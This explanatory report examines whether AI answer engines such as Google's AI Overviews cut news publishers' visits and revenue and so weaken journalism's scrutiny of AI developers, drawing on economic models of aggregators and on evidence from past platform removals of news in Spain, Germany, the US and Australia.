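# Do AI answer engines weaken the journalism that societies use to oversee AI?

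## How answer engines, news revenue and scrutiny of AI are connected

An answer engine replies to a question with a written answer composed from other people's web pages. Google's version, the AI Overview, is an AI-written summary that usually appears above the ordinary links on the results page. Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, do much the same in a conversation. Both can give readers the substance of an article without a visit to its publisher, and news organisations fear losing the income those visits bring. Journalists supply part of what the public knows about the companies that build AI, so if answer engines reduce newsrooms' income, they might also reduce scrutiny of their own makers.

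Chatbots are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey across dozens of countries in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Users have to choose a chatbot, but Google shows its AI Overviews by default and handles about 90% of the world's searches, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) estimates that these summaries appeared at the top of roughly a tenth of US results pages. Publishers' search traffic fell 40% in the year to July 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Chartbeat reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), though a fall of that kind can have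 several causes.

### From a question to a written answer

An answer engine retrieves pages that seem relevant, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In its guide for website owners, Google says it retrieves pages using its ordinary search index and ranking systems, plus a technique it calls query fan-out, in which the model writes several related queries and collects results for those too. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds may lead to further searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The model's reply includes links to pages that support it.

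Services differ in how closely they follow this pattern. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared systems that searched the web before every reply with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that decided for each query whether to search, and cited far fewer pages as a result. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines an answer engine more narrowly, as a system that attributes the claims in its reply to a set of cited web sources. The looser definition above is more useful here, because a publisher can lose a reader to an answer whether or not the answer cites the publisher.

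A reader might want to know why a city stopped using a face-recognition system. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the reader has to open one to find out. An aggregator such as Google News, which gathers headlines, extracts and links from many publishers, might show a headline and an opening line, but these often aren't enough to answer the question, though sometimes they are. An answer engine gives the reason in a paragraph.

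Economists describe two opposing effects of such intermediaries on publishers. The substitution effect is the visits a publisher loses because the intermediary satisfies readers, and the market-expansion effect is the visits it gains because the intermediary helps readers find it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, argue that earlier findings about aggregators can't simply be applied to AI Overviews, because an aggregator mainly sends readers on to other sites, while an answer engine can meet their need itself. Google disputes the pessimistic view of AI Overviews. By their account, Google says that the summaries make searching easier, so people search more, and that the links in them send readers to helpful pages.

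### What a visit is worth

A visit earns a publisher money in three ways. Advertising brings in money immediately, since more page views give the publisher more advertising space to sell. Subscription revenue takes longer, because a reader usually comes across a site many times, and runs into its paywall, before subscribing. Recognition takes longer still to bring in money, and its value is hard to measure. A reader who notices which publisher ran a story may come back directly, sign up for a newsletter or buy a ticket to an event.

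Most publishers mix these. The Reuters Institute asked 280 digital leaders in 51 countries and territories which sources of revenue they were focusing on. Subscription and membership came first, at 76%, ahead of display advertising (68%), "native" advertising that imitates the look of articles (64%) and events (54%). These percentages are shares of publishers, not of revenue. Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies, but only 20% of those surveyed expected substantial income from that. Half expected a minor contribution and another fifth expected nothing.

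Publishers may keep some of the recognition even when readers don't visit their sites. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, whom Abu-Fadel quotes, argues that a publisher cited in most answers on a subject becomes better known to readers and gains a stronger position in commercial negotiations. That is plausible, but it is a sales pitch that publishers hope to make, and Eeman offered it as a hypothetical.

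The effect on journalism also depends on which pages lose visits. Google turns off AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially breaking stories, and the Reuters Institute expects sites that specialise in weather, television listings, horoscopes and lifestyle advice to be more exposed. An investigation into an AI company might therefore keep all its readers. But at a general newspaper, the television listings may help pay for the investigation, in which case losing visits to the listings would leave less money for it.

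### Why reporting is expensive and its findings are free

Original reporting is published information that a newsroom gathered itself and that was not already available elsewhere. Google described a similar test in *Elevating original reporting in Search*, where it told the people who rate its search results to give top marks to news reporting with information that "would not otherwise have been known had the article not revealed it". It conceded in the same post that no absolute definition exists. A single story can mix original and secondhand material, so researchers who try to count original reporting have to decide what qualifies.

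Nearly all the cost of such work falls on the first copy. Suppose an investigation takes two reporters six months and costs $150,000. The cost is almost the same whether a thousand people read it or a million. Economists call such information a public good because one person's reading does not use it up, and it is hard to keep people who have not paid from learning it. Nieman Lab's *thinking about the economics of news over coffee* (2009) illustrates the point with a promotion in which customers paid for a coffee and got the newspaper free. Coffee is easy to price because only one person can drink each cup. Digital copying makes the problem worse, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), because sharing a story widely costs essentially nothing while its producer still has to recover the original expense.

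Copyright offers limited help. It protects a reporter's wording but lets anyone repeat the facts, which helps public debate but disadvantages whoever paid to find them. In 2022 the US Copyright Office studied whether press publishers needed extra rights against aggregators and recommended none. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Copyright Office Reports Significant Obstacles for Press Publishers*, the office thought that headlines and opening lines mostly reproduce unprotected facts and ideas. The office has been more critical of AI summaries. In a later report, which the publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance quotes with approval, it considered a summary of a retrieved news article less likely than a hyperlink to be "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. This is one of the factors US courts weigh when deciding whether copying is fair. Even if publishers won completely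 on that point, copyright would protect only their wording, and a rival, human or machine, could still report in different words that the city dropped its face-recognition system, and why.

### Who oversees AI developers, and what they know

An AI developer is a company that builds AI models. A deployer uses them on the public or its customers, as a city police force does with a face-recognition system. A newspaper can cover deployers in its own town very well without ever reporting on a developer.

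Several groups share the job of overseeing AI developers, and they need different things. Regulators can demand documents where the law allows it, but they first need a reason to look. Legislators can call witnesses, but they have to know what to ask. Courts can get the most information from inside a company, because a judge may order it to hand over internal emails, but only after somebody has sued. Researchers test the models they can get access to. Investors read company accounts and try to predict lawsuits and bans. Voters rely on their own experience of the products and on what they learn from the news and other people.

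Plenty of this information comes from outside any newsroom:

- Developers publish reports on what their models can do and how they tested them. The company decides what goes in.
- Outside evaluators run their own tests, often with the developer's cooperation and on terms it has agreed to.
- Mandatory filings, such as a listed company's accounts or the incident reports that some laws require, cover what the statute asks for and little else.
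- Leaks come from insiders, who may go to a reporter but may also go to a regulator or post the material themselves.

Journalism overlaps with all four, so its own contribution is easy to overcount. An article that restates a developer's safety report is news coverage but not original reporting. A leaked memo is harder to classify because the insider took the risk, but the reporter may have spent weeks confirming that the memo was real and finding out what it meant. Public databases of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm, complicate the count further because they rely in part on news articles. A sensible way to judge journalism's contribution in each case is to ask what the overseers would have known, and how soon, if the newsroom had not done the work. Timing matters because a fact that surfaces in court three years later may come too late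 to affect the decision it bore on.

### The chain of claims

The argument that answer engines weaken oversight of AI is a chain of four claims. A fifth claim branches off from the chain and concerns the data AI systems learn from. We can say in advance what would show each of the five to be false.

1. Answers replace visits. This link fails if publishers get as many visits with the answers as they would have had without them. The cleanest demonstration would be to hide AI Overviews from a random half of users and find that both halves click through to publishers equally often. A drop in traffic, taken alone, does not establish the link, since readers may have left for video or simply lost interest after an election.

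2. Lost visits cut revenue. It would be false if publishers that lost visits to answer engines earned as much as similar publishers that did not. The missing readers might have been people who glanced at one page and never subscribed, or licensing fees might have made up the difference.

3. Lost revenue cuts original reporting. The observation to look for is a group of newsrooms that lost income and still published as much original reporting as comparable newsrooms whose income held up. Editors can cut rewritten agency copy first, and some owners will run at a loss for years. A count of articles cannot settle this, because a newsroom can replace one investigation with forty rewrites.

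4. Less reporting weakens scrutiny of AI. If overseers learned the same facts about developers at about the same time, and acted on them as often, in places and periods with less reporting, this link would be false. It would also fail if the lost reporting had never dealt with AI developers in the first place, which is a real possibility where the losses fall on small local papers.

5. Less reporting degrades training data. Here the test is for machine-learning researchers: train otherwise identical models with and without a steady supply of fresh reporting, and see whether the second group does worse, particularly on recent events. No difference would count against the claim. So would evidence that court records, official documents and other sources fill the gap.

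The last two links both start from the third, but neither depends on the other. Models could get worse while regulators stayed well informed, or the reverse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the possibility of a loop in which weaker incentives to publish erode the content that the answers rely on. This could happen even if AI companies never trained on another news article, because an answer engine also needs pages to retrieve when somebody asks a question.

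Each link can be real and still pass on only part of the loss, so a large effect at the first link is weak evidence about the fourth. For example, if a hypothetical publisher gets 40% of its visits from search and answer engines take a quarter of those, total visits fall by 10%. If half of its income varies in proportion to visits, income falls by 5%. The effect on original reporting then depends on what the editor cuts. An even cut across the newsroom would reduce it by 5%, dropping the horoscopes instead may not reduce it at all, and closing the investigations desk because it is the most expensive could eliminate most of it.

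### How researchers separate an effect from a trend

Researchers can study the first link with randomised experiments because they can change what people see on a screen. They cannot randomly choose which newspapers lose income, so studies of the later links mostly rely on events that affected some publishers or places but not others. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

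Suppose an answer engine launches in one country but not in its neighbour. Before the launch, an index of average monthly visits to news sites is 100 in both countries. Afterwards, it is 88 in the country with the answer engine and 96 in the neighbour.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Unaffected group | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| Estimated effect | | | −8 |

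Visits to the affected group fell by 12 points after the launch, from 100 to 88. Visits also fell by 4 points where nothing launched, so the method assumes that the affected group would have fallen to 96 without the launch. The estimated effect is therefore (88 − 100) − (96 − 100) = −8 points, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would give −12.

The estimate depends on the assumed 96, which nobody can observe. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call the assumption parallel trends, meaning that without the event, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. If the first country had just come out of an election year and its news traffic would have fallen to 91 anyway, the true effect would be −3, but the calculation would still give −8. Researchers usually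 check whether the two groups moved together before the event. This check is worthwhile, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence.

The comparison also requires that the event had no effects before it happened. This condition would fail if publishers had laid off staff in anticipation of the launch. The event must also not affect the comparison group. If readers in the neighbouring country had found a way to use the new service too, that country's 96 would already include some of the damage, and the estimate would be too small.

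Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this design to study AI Overviews, which Google added to ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 but began adding in the European Union only in early 2025. They matched about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, made a similar set of matches with French, and compared monthly visits from search engines before and after May 2024. They compared proportional changes instead of raw counts because the average English article drew more than 4,000 such visits a month before the launch, while its German counterpart drew about 620. Language is only a rough proxy for country, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Many readers of the English articles therefore had little or no exposure to the US launch, and any effect on those who did see the summaries should be larger than the average the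 study estimates.

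## What economic models predict about intermediaries and investment in reporting

Economists were modelling the dispute between publishers and intermediaries long before answer engines existed. Around 2010, the intermediary was Google News. Publishers accused it of profiting from their work, and Google replied that it sent them readers. The models that came out of that dispute assume that visits bring in money, and are used to calculate how much a publisher should invest in its articles once an intermediary starts summarising them. They show what the effect on journalism depends on, but not how large it is.

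### When a summary sends on more readers than it keeps

Dellarocas, Katona and Rand (2012), in *Media, Aggregators and the Link Economy*, model publishers that all cover the same story. Each chooses the quality of its article, and the cost rises with the square of the quality, so each improvement costs more than the last. Better sites attract more readers, but all sites also compete with other activities, such as watching television or talking to friends. A publisher's income depends on how many readers it has and how long they stay, and readers stay longer for better articles. The model then adds an aggregator, which writes no articles of its own and links to one publisher's article, usually the best, with a short summary. A share ρ of the aggregator's readers are satisfied with the summary, and the rest click through to the article.

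Suppose two publishers have articles of equal quality c, and the outside alternatives have an appeal of µ. The audience divides in proportion to appeal. If c and µ both equal 1, each publisher gets a third of the audience and the outside alternatives get the last third. The aggregator offers the same quality as the articles it links to, so once it enters, the two publishers, the aggregator and the outside alternatives get a quarter each. If all the aggregator's readers click, and divide evenly between the publishers, each publisher ends up with 37.5% of the audience, which is more than it started with. If nobody clicks, each is left with 25%. The publishers break even when a third of the aggregator's readers stop at the summary. In general, they gain if

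ρ < µ / (2c + µ)

The market-expansion effect here comes entirely from µ. If everyone who might read the story already reads it on a publisher's site, µ is zero and the aggregator can only take readers away from publishers.

This calculation holds quality fixed. Dellarocas and colleagues also let publishers adjust it, knowing that the aggregator is more likely to link to the better article. For two equal publishers with no outside audience, and an aggregator whose chance of picking each article is proportional to its quality, their formulas give the following results (the units are arbitrary):

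| | Quality of each article | Profit of each publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.75 | 0.094 |
| All the aggregator's readers click | 0.81 | 0.078 |
| None of the aggregator's readers click | 0.50 | 0.042 |

When readers click, publishers compete harder for the link, which improves their articles but lowers their profits. If readers never click, publishers have no reason to compete for the link, and quality drops by a third regardless of the size of the outside audience. Because profits and quality can move in opposite directions, publishers' profits are a poor guide to the quality of their journalism, at least in this model.

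Newspapers cover many subjects and can't cover all of them well. *News Aggregators and Competition Among Newspapers on the Internet* (Jeon and Nasr, 2014) includes this limit in a model of two newspapers with different politics. Each chooses up to half of the issues to cover in depth and covers the rest cheaply. Without an aggregator, a reader reads only one newspaper. The aggregator links to the best article on each issue, so its users see good work from both newspapers but also read more articles whose slant they dislike.

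Suppose one reader of each newspaper switches from its home page to the aggregator. Each newspaper loses the attention its reader used to spend on the home page, which we count as one unit. That reader still clicks on the newspaper's in-depth articles, and now the rival's former reader does too, having never seen them before. If the newspaper covers a share q of issues in depth, and in-depth coverage of every issue would hold a reader for δ units, the new reader adds δq units of attention. The newspaper gains if δq exceeds 1. For example, a newspaper that covers 40% of issues in depth gains if δ is above 2.5.

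When this condition holds strongly enough, the two newspapers specialise in different issues and both invest more. If one newspaper improves, it draws readers to the aggregator, where they also find the other's articles. Profits may still fall if in-depth work is expensive. When the condition fails, the newspapers cover the same issues, which leaves the aggregator with nothing to add. They can shut it out this way only because there are two of them. In a version where many small outlets also supply the aggregator, they can't, and quality can fall if δ is low.

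Jeon and Nasr inferred from early studies of Google News that δq was above 1. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also read the evidence, including what happened when Google News closed in Spain, as mostly showing that aggregators help publishers. But "quality" in these models is whatever attracts readers and links. Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, point out that publishers can seek visibility on an aggregator by publishing unique investigative journalism or by writing misleading headlines, and that only the journalism benefits society.

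### What changes when the reader has no need to click

Both models depend on readers clicking through to the article. Dellarocas and colleagues included the case where nobody does (ρ = 1) as a worst-case benchmark. They thought it would probably break copyright law in most practical settings, because the intermediary would have to reproduce everything important in the article. An answer engine can come close to this case by paraphrasing the article.

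How well the intermediary picks its sources also matters less. In the model of Dellarocas and colleagues, an aggregator's skill at finding the better article affects investment only through the readers it sends on. An answer engine that sends no readers on could recognise the best reporting on a subject and still give nobody a reason to produce it.

We can make a similar change to Jeon and Nasr's model, in which readers always click on an in-depth article, by assuming that a share a of the intermediary's users are satisfied by its answer and don't click. The newspaper then loses its own former readers' home-page visits and some of their article readings, and it gains fewer readings from the rival's former readers. If the intermediary's audience stays the same size, the condition for a gain becomes δq(1 − 2a) > 1. With a at 20%, the newspaper that covers 40% of issues in depth needs δ above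 about 4.2, up from 2.5. Once half the users are satisfied, the newspaper can't gain, however many issues it covers in depth.

In these models, an extra search benefits a publisher only if the person clicks through to its site, so answer engines could lead people to search more, as Google says they do, without helping publishers.

### Which stories stop paying

Publishers in these models adjust quality smoothly, whereas editors mostly decide story by story. For example, a hypothetical story that draws 300,000 visits at 4 cents each earns $12,000. If 35% of those visits come from search, and search visits fall by a fifth, the story loses 21,000 visits and its revenue falls by 7%, to $11,160. A story that costs $11,500 to produce would now lose money, while one that costs $9,000 would still make a smaller profit.

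The effect on output therefore depends on how many stories cost between $11,160 and $12,000. Suppose an editor has 100 story ideas, each of which would have earned $12,000. The 7% fall in revenue makes ten or eleven of them unprofitable if their costs are spread evenly between $4,000 and $12,000, but none if they all cost less than $11,000. A study that measured only the fall in revenue could not distinguish between these two cases.

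Many investigations are probably not near the margin when judged by the revenue from their own visits. The investigation in the previous section's example cost $150,000. With 300,000 visits, it would have lost $138,000 before the answer engine arrived and would lose $138,840 afterwards. An editor who accepted the first loss would probably accept the second. Newsrooms do this kind of work because an owner, a donor or the subscribers want it, or because other stories pay for it.

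The danger is greatest in the last case. If a newsroom keeps publishing 1,000 ordinary stories a year and each earns $840 less, it loses $840,000, which would have paid for five investigations with some money left over. The editor might cut something else instead, but the newsroom's whole budget is a better guide to the risk than the investigation's own traffic.

Cheaper kinds of original reporting could be more directly exposed to falling revenue. Three days of reporting on a lawsuit against an AI company might cost $1,500, and a specialist story might bring in about the same amount. A 7% fall in revenue could be enough to make the editor choose something else.

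### Why an engine may not pay for reporting it needs

Because an answer engine needs fresh pages to retrieve, its owner has some interest in keeping reporters employed. In the earlier example, a story costs $11,500 and now earns $11,160, so a payment of $340 would save it. If five engine owners would each gain $100 from being able to draw on the story, their combined gain of $500 would more than cover that payment. But no owner would gain enough to pay the $340 alone, and each would do best if the others paid and it used the story anyway. Unless they can agree to share the cost, nobody writes the story, whereas a single owner that stood to gain the whole $500 would pay.

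Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, works out how this problem develops over time. The model treats the pages that engines can read as a shared resource, much like a fishery. It has two kinds of active player:

- Publishers differ in quality, θ, from 0 to 1. Each decides whether to let engines read its pages.
- Engines each choose an extraction rate, e, which is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. At 0 the engine is an ordinary search engine. At 1 it answers everything and sends nobody on.

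In Peyronnet's model, a publisher of quality θ that stays open to answer engines earns r(1 − e)θ, where r is the value of search visits per unit of quality and e is the share of that value the engines keep. If it blocks the engines, it earns ωθ − κ, where ω is the value of alternatives such as subscriptions per unit of quality and κ is the fixed cost of leaving. In a numerical example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3. The best publisher, with a quality of 1, would earn 0.3 by leaving, so it stays until engines keep more than 70% of the value. A publisher of quality 0.5 would earn nothing by leaving, so it never leaves. The best publishers therefore leave first, and the average quality of the content available to engines falls.

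An engine's payoff is its extraction rate multiplied by the quality and volume of open pages. Volume grows with the income of the publishers who stay open, and shrinks as old pages go out of date. Peyronnet also assumes that higher extraction leads publishers to produce more material that dates quickly, such as live updates. In the example, once engines keep more than about 74% of the value, pages expire faster than publishers can afford to replace them, and the open web eventually disappears.

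A lone engine that optimizes for the long run stays well below this threshold and keeps 54%. One that optimizes only for the quality of today's answers raises its rate to at least 70%, because its current answers don't get worse until the best publishers start to leave. Peyronnet then adds competitors of equal size, all optimizing for the long run, and looks for the equilibrium, where no engine can do better by changing its own rate. The extraction rates below are Peyronnet's, and the other two columns follow from the same formulas.

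| Number of engines | Extraction rate | Volume of open pages (share of maximum) | Engines' combined payoff (one engine = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 63% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 52% | 95 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 36% | 74 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 33% | 69 |

The engines end up worse off as a group even though each is planning ahead. An engine that sends more readers to publishers bears the whole cost, but with ten engines it gets only a tenth of the benefit. Peyronnet notes that if the engines differed in size, concentration would matter more than their number. This problem should therefore be smaller in a market that Google dominates than in a market of ten equal rivals.

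To judge welfare, Peyronnet adds the users' benefit to the engines' payoff. Users prefer a fuller answer to each question because one person's click doesn't affect what publishers produce. But the extraction rate that serves users best over the long run is no higher than the rate a single far-sighted engine would choose, and is generally lower. If a company tunes its product by measuring satisfaction with each answer, more extraction would keep scoring better, even past the point where the open web can't renew itself. Including publishers' income in welfare would lower the best rate further.

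The collapse depends on the model's assumption that search visits to open pages pay for all new content, which fits newspapers badly. Peyronnet leaves out income from sources such as direct visits and donations because it doesn't affect the choice between staying open and leaving, but that money also pays reporters, and enough of it would prevent the collapse. A publisher that shuts out the engines also disappears from the model's web, though it may be reporting as much as ever for its subscribers. The model is therefore more informative about what engines can read than about what the public can find out. Peyronnet chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

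Two other recent models lead to similar warnings. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) finds that a platform that gives too little weight to future content will return too few visits to sustain costly information, even if its answers are accurate and its users rational. The paper also describes a feedback loop. Visits help search engines judge which sources are good, so losing them makes ordinary search worse and sends still more people to AI. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a search engine can hurt its own long-term profit this way, because users leave when the content gets worse. The agreement among all three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume that visits motivate or pay for content. Peyronnet cites a counterexample by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training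 on users' contributions can raise overall quality, but that model concerns volunteers' contributions and not work that depends on advertising.

### Whether licences or exclusive deals would solve the problem

One solution is for engines to pay for the reporting they use. If a publisher can refuse access to engines that don't pay, none can use its reporting for free. An exclusive deal also gives an engine a reason to pay a story's full value, because no other engine can use the story.

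Exclusive deals are hard to maintain for news because facts spread. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) reports that a news fact cited in an AI answer appears, on average, in the reporting of 22.4 publishers. One filed it first, and the others confirmed it independently or repeated it. An engine without a licence from the first publisher can usually get the same fact from one of the others. An exclusive deal might still buy a head start on a scoop, or details that nobody else has copied. If exclusivity did hold, people who used other engines would not get the information, and rival publishers could lose out. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) notes that if Spain's compulsory fee on links to news had been voluntary, some publishers could have struck exclusive deals with Google at their competitors' expense.

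Ordinary licences avoid these problems but depend on a credible threat to leave. Before 2026, a site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to accept fewer visits from Google's ordinary results. After an order from the UK competition authority, Google introduced a setting that removes this penalty, and opened it to all sites on August 31, 2026. Liu (2026), *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, examined nearly 15,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so seemed the most likely to opt out. A week after the setting opened to all sites, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them, and there was no sign of a later exodus by mid-November. Liu argues that sites stay because leaving would lose them some clicks and give their place to a competitor. Publishers could still use the setting to bargain, but a threat that almost nobody carries out is unlikely to raise licence fees much. The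 old arrangement may also have put rival engines at a disadvantage, because they have no comparable search traffic to offer and would have to pay for content that Google gets free.

According to *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), negotiated bulk licences also don't scale to thousands of small publishers, and they put the same price on everything in an archive, whether it is valuable or routine. An auction wouldn't reveal the right price either, because one crawler reading a page doesn't stop another from reading it, so there is nothing scarce to bid for.

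Even where publishers have strong rights and can enforce them, a dominant buyer can underpay. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company that buys content from many creators to train on. Suppose a creator's work is entirely original, so that each unit of effort, h, adds one unit of value. The effort costs the creator ch²/2, where c is a constant, and society does best when h = 1/c. To get effort h, the company must pay ch per unit, or ch² in total. Its profit is highest at h = 1/(2c), half the ideal. The shortfall is smaller for work that largely duplicates other people's. In a market of very many similar creators, effort settles at about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the difference between original and duplicative work an "originality penalty".

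If the same thing happened in news, licences would fall furthest short for exclusive investigations. That is far from certain, because the model concerns training data and assumes that the buyer can measure effort and pay for it directly. The model still points to a dilemma about market structure. If there are many engines, each has a reason to let the others pay for reporting. A single dominant engine would capture the benefit of new reporting and so have a reason to fund it, but it could also dictate a low price.

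Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays more to those whose work adds the most. In their model this restores the ideal level of effort, provided that the intermediary knows everything it needs to about the creators. Peyronnet also favours collective bargaining, and suggests tying payments to the flow of new material, since a licence for old articles doesn't directly fund new ones. Chan proposes royalties that replace the visits a publisher has lost. But payment alone doesn't stop the overuse in Peyronnet's model, because each engine would still gain by keeping a little more of the value for itself. The engines would also have to send more readers back.

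How much an AI company will pay for reporting also depends on what other material it can get for free. Nielsen (2026) observes in *How might the incentives for (news) content to ground AI output* that AI companies pay very few publishers and send most of them very little traffic. But strategic communicators want AI systems to use their material because it helps them achieve their goals, so they have good reason to make it easy for crawlers to read. AI developers' own press offices presumably belong in this group. An answer engine can use a developer's announcement of a new AI model for free, so the company that runs the engine may see little reason to pay a reporter to check the announcement.

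## What happened when platforms removed news

In the models above, an intermediary can raise or lower publishers' visits, depending on how many of its users click and how many would have found the story anyway. Since 2009, Google and Facebook have each removed news from a service at short notice, usually because a government or a news organisation wanted them to pay for it. Researchers have used these removals to check what happens in practice. Laws and contracts determined the timing, rather than anything newsrooms were doing, so the change in traffic gives a fair idea of what the service had contributed. The removals mostly test how intermediaries affect visits, which is the first link in the chain.

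### Google News leaves Spain

In 2014 Spain changed its copyright law so that any service posting links and excerpts from news articles had to pay the publishers, who could not waive the fee. Google News carried no advertising, and Google said the fee would make it unprofitable. Google closed the Spanish edition on December 16, five days after announcing the decision.

Athey and colleagues studied the effect on readers, using browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. They paired 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 non-users who read similar news from January 7, 2015 onwards, when nobody had Google News. They took similar reading in this period as a sign of similar tastes, because before the closure Google News was influencing what half of them read. They then compared what the people in each pair had read in the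 weeks before the closure. Any difference should be the effect of Google News, as long as the service had left no lasting habits.

While Google News was open, its users read about 20% more news than their counterparts, counting the pages of Google News itself, and viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' own sites. The effect differed by type of page and size of outlet:

| | Change in page views with Google News |
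|---|---|
| Articles, all outlets | +28.8% |
| Publishers' home pages, all outlets | −8.5% |
| All pages, 20 largest outlets | +2.2% (not statistically significant) |
| All pages, smaller outlets | +26.3% |

(These are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentages when small and understate the larger gains.)

The largest outlets gained article views from Google News but lost about 14% of their home-page views, so their total page views stayed roughly the same. Because home pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue, a big newspaper could have earned less from the same number of page views. That may help explain why the bigger Spanish publishers had campaigned for the law.

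After the closure, readers had the most trouble replacing news on subjects that their usual outlets covered thinly. In a statistical model that separated the characteristics of each story, thin coverage alone accounted for a drop of about 30% in reading, breaking news for a drop of about 22%, and "hard" news, meaning anything except sport and celebrities, for a drop of about 14%. Reading of breaking stories on thinly covered subjects fell by almost 70%. Reporting on an AI developer would often fit this description, since it is hard news on a subject that many newspapers rarely cover.

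Calzada and Gil counted visits to outlets instead of following individual readers. Using desktop traffic estimates from the measurement firm SimilarWeb and French outlets as the comparison group, they found that daily visits to Spanish outlets fell by between 8% and 14%. Outlets with fewer visits lost proportionally more. They also found signs that online advertising revenue fell, which is some of the little evidence these episodes provide on the second link. According to *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, sports and regional outlets were affected most and business outlets showed no significant loss. Business outlets are more likely than most to cover AI developers, but this result offers little reassurance because the 2016 draft of the study lists only five Spanish business sites, too few to detect a moderate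 loss reliably.

The two estimates describe different groups, although Athey and colleagues treat their similar size as support for their own estimate, which covers only people who used Google News. If those people viewed a third of all pages, a 10% fall in their reading would cut the total by only about 3%, well short of 8%. Part of the gap may arise because the studies count different things. Someone who follows five separate links from Google News can make five visits, while someone who opens five articles from a newspaper's home page makes one.

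The studies also disagree about readers who go straight to a publisher's site. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users did this more after the closure, as you would expect of people who had lost a shortcut. But Calzada and Gil found in their draft that direct visits fell by 14%. They suggest that Google News had made readers aware of outlets they later visited on their own. Spanish and French traffic may instead have drifted apart for unrelated reasons. The terrorist attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo sent French news traffic up sharply in January 2015. Allowing for a separate French trend cut the draft's estimated loss from about 20% to 11%. Both studies point to a loss of visits, but the range of 8% to 14% may overstate it.

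### When Google showed less text

Germany took a milder approach than Spain. Under a 2013 law, publishers could charge aggregators for using more than brief excerpts, or waive the fee. Google asked them to waive it, but more than 200 publishers refused, including Axel Springer, which owns the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*. On October 23, 2014, Google stopped showing images and longer excerpts from their stories, though it still linked to them. On November 5, the publishers agreed to waive the fee.

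Calzada and Gil found no significant change in daily visits across all the outlets that had refused, but an 8% fall at those controlled by Axel Springer. The company's chief executive said its traffic from Google News had dropped by almost 80%. Both figures could be right, because most readers reached its sites without using Google News.

The German result shows that an excerpt can draw readers to an article instead of replacing it. It's less clear that journalism as a whole lost anything. Axel Springer's rivals kept their images and longer excerpts, so some readers probably clicked on a rival's version of the same story. The draft compares Axel Springer's outlets with other German outlets, which may have gained those readers. If Axel Springer lost 4% of its visits and the others gained 4%, the draft's method would show a gap of about 8%, even though some of the missing visits had gone to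 other outlets.

An earlier dispute in the United States involved much more text. The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency owned by American newspapers and broadcasters. Google had a contract to host AP stories on its own pages for 30 days each, so readers could finish a story without leaving Google. On December 23, 2009, with the contract about to expire, Google stopped adding new AP stories for about seven weeks. Yahoo! News, which hosted AP stories in much the same way, kept them throughout.

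*Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) compared where people went immediately after visiting Google News and Yahoo! News. When Google News had no AP stories, the odds that its users went next to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28% relative to Yahoo! News. The fall was concentrated among local news sites and those with a national reputation for quality. Chiou and Tucker roughly estimate that American news sites lost 110 million visits a month, but this estimate relies on Google's claim that it sent publishers a billion clicks a month.

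Chiou and Tucker also looked at October 2010, when AP stories were fully back, and found that the odds had risen by 96%. The return of AP stories can't explain all of that rise, because if the odds fell to 72% of their original level, a 39% rise would restore them. Something else must have changed in the intervening nine months. Google redesigned Google News that June and added a strip of local headlines, which may be part of the reason, although a study of the redesign that Calzada and Gil describe found only small increases in visits to local news. The estimate from the removal is more trustworthy because it covers only a few weeks and because Chiou and Tucker found no similar dip the previous winter.

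### Facebook's blocks in Australia and Canada

In February 2021, Australia was preparing a law, the News Media Bargaining Code, to make platforms share advertising income with publishers. Facebook responded by blocking news there for just over a week, as the media researcher Axel Bruns recounts. According to Chartbeat's *When Australian media went dark on Facebook*, Facebook's share of domestic visits to Australian news sites fell from more than 10% to below 2% within hours. If none of the lost Facebook readers had reached the sites another way, total domestic visits would have fallen by roughly 8%.

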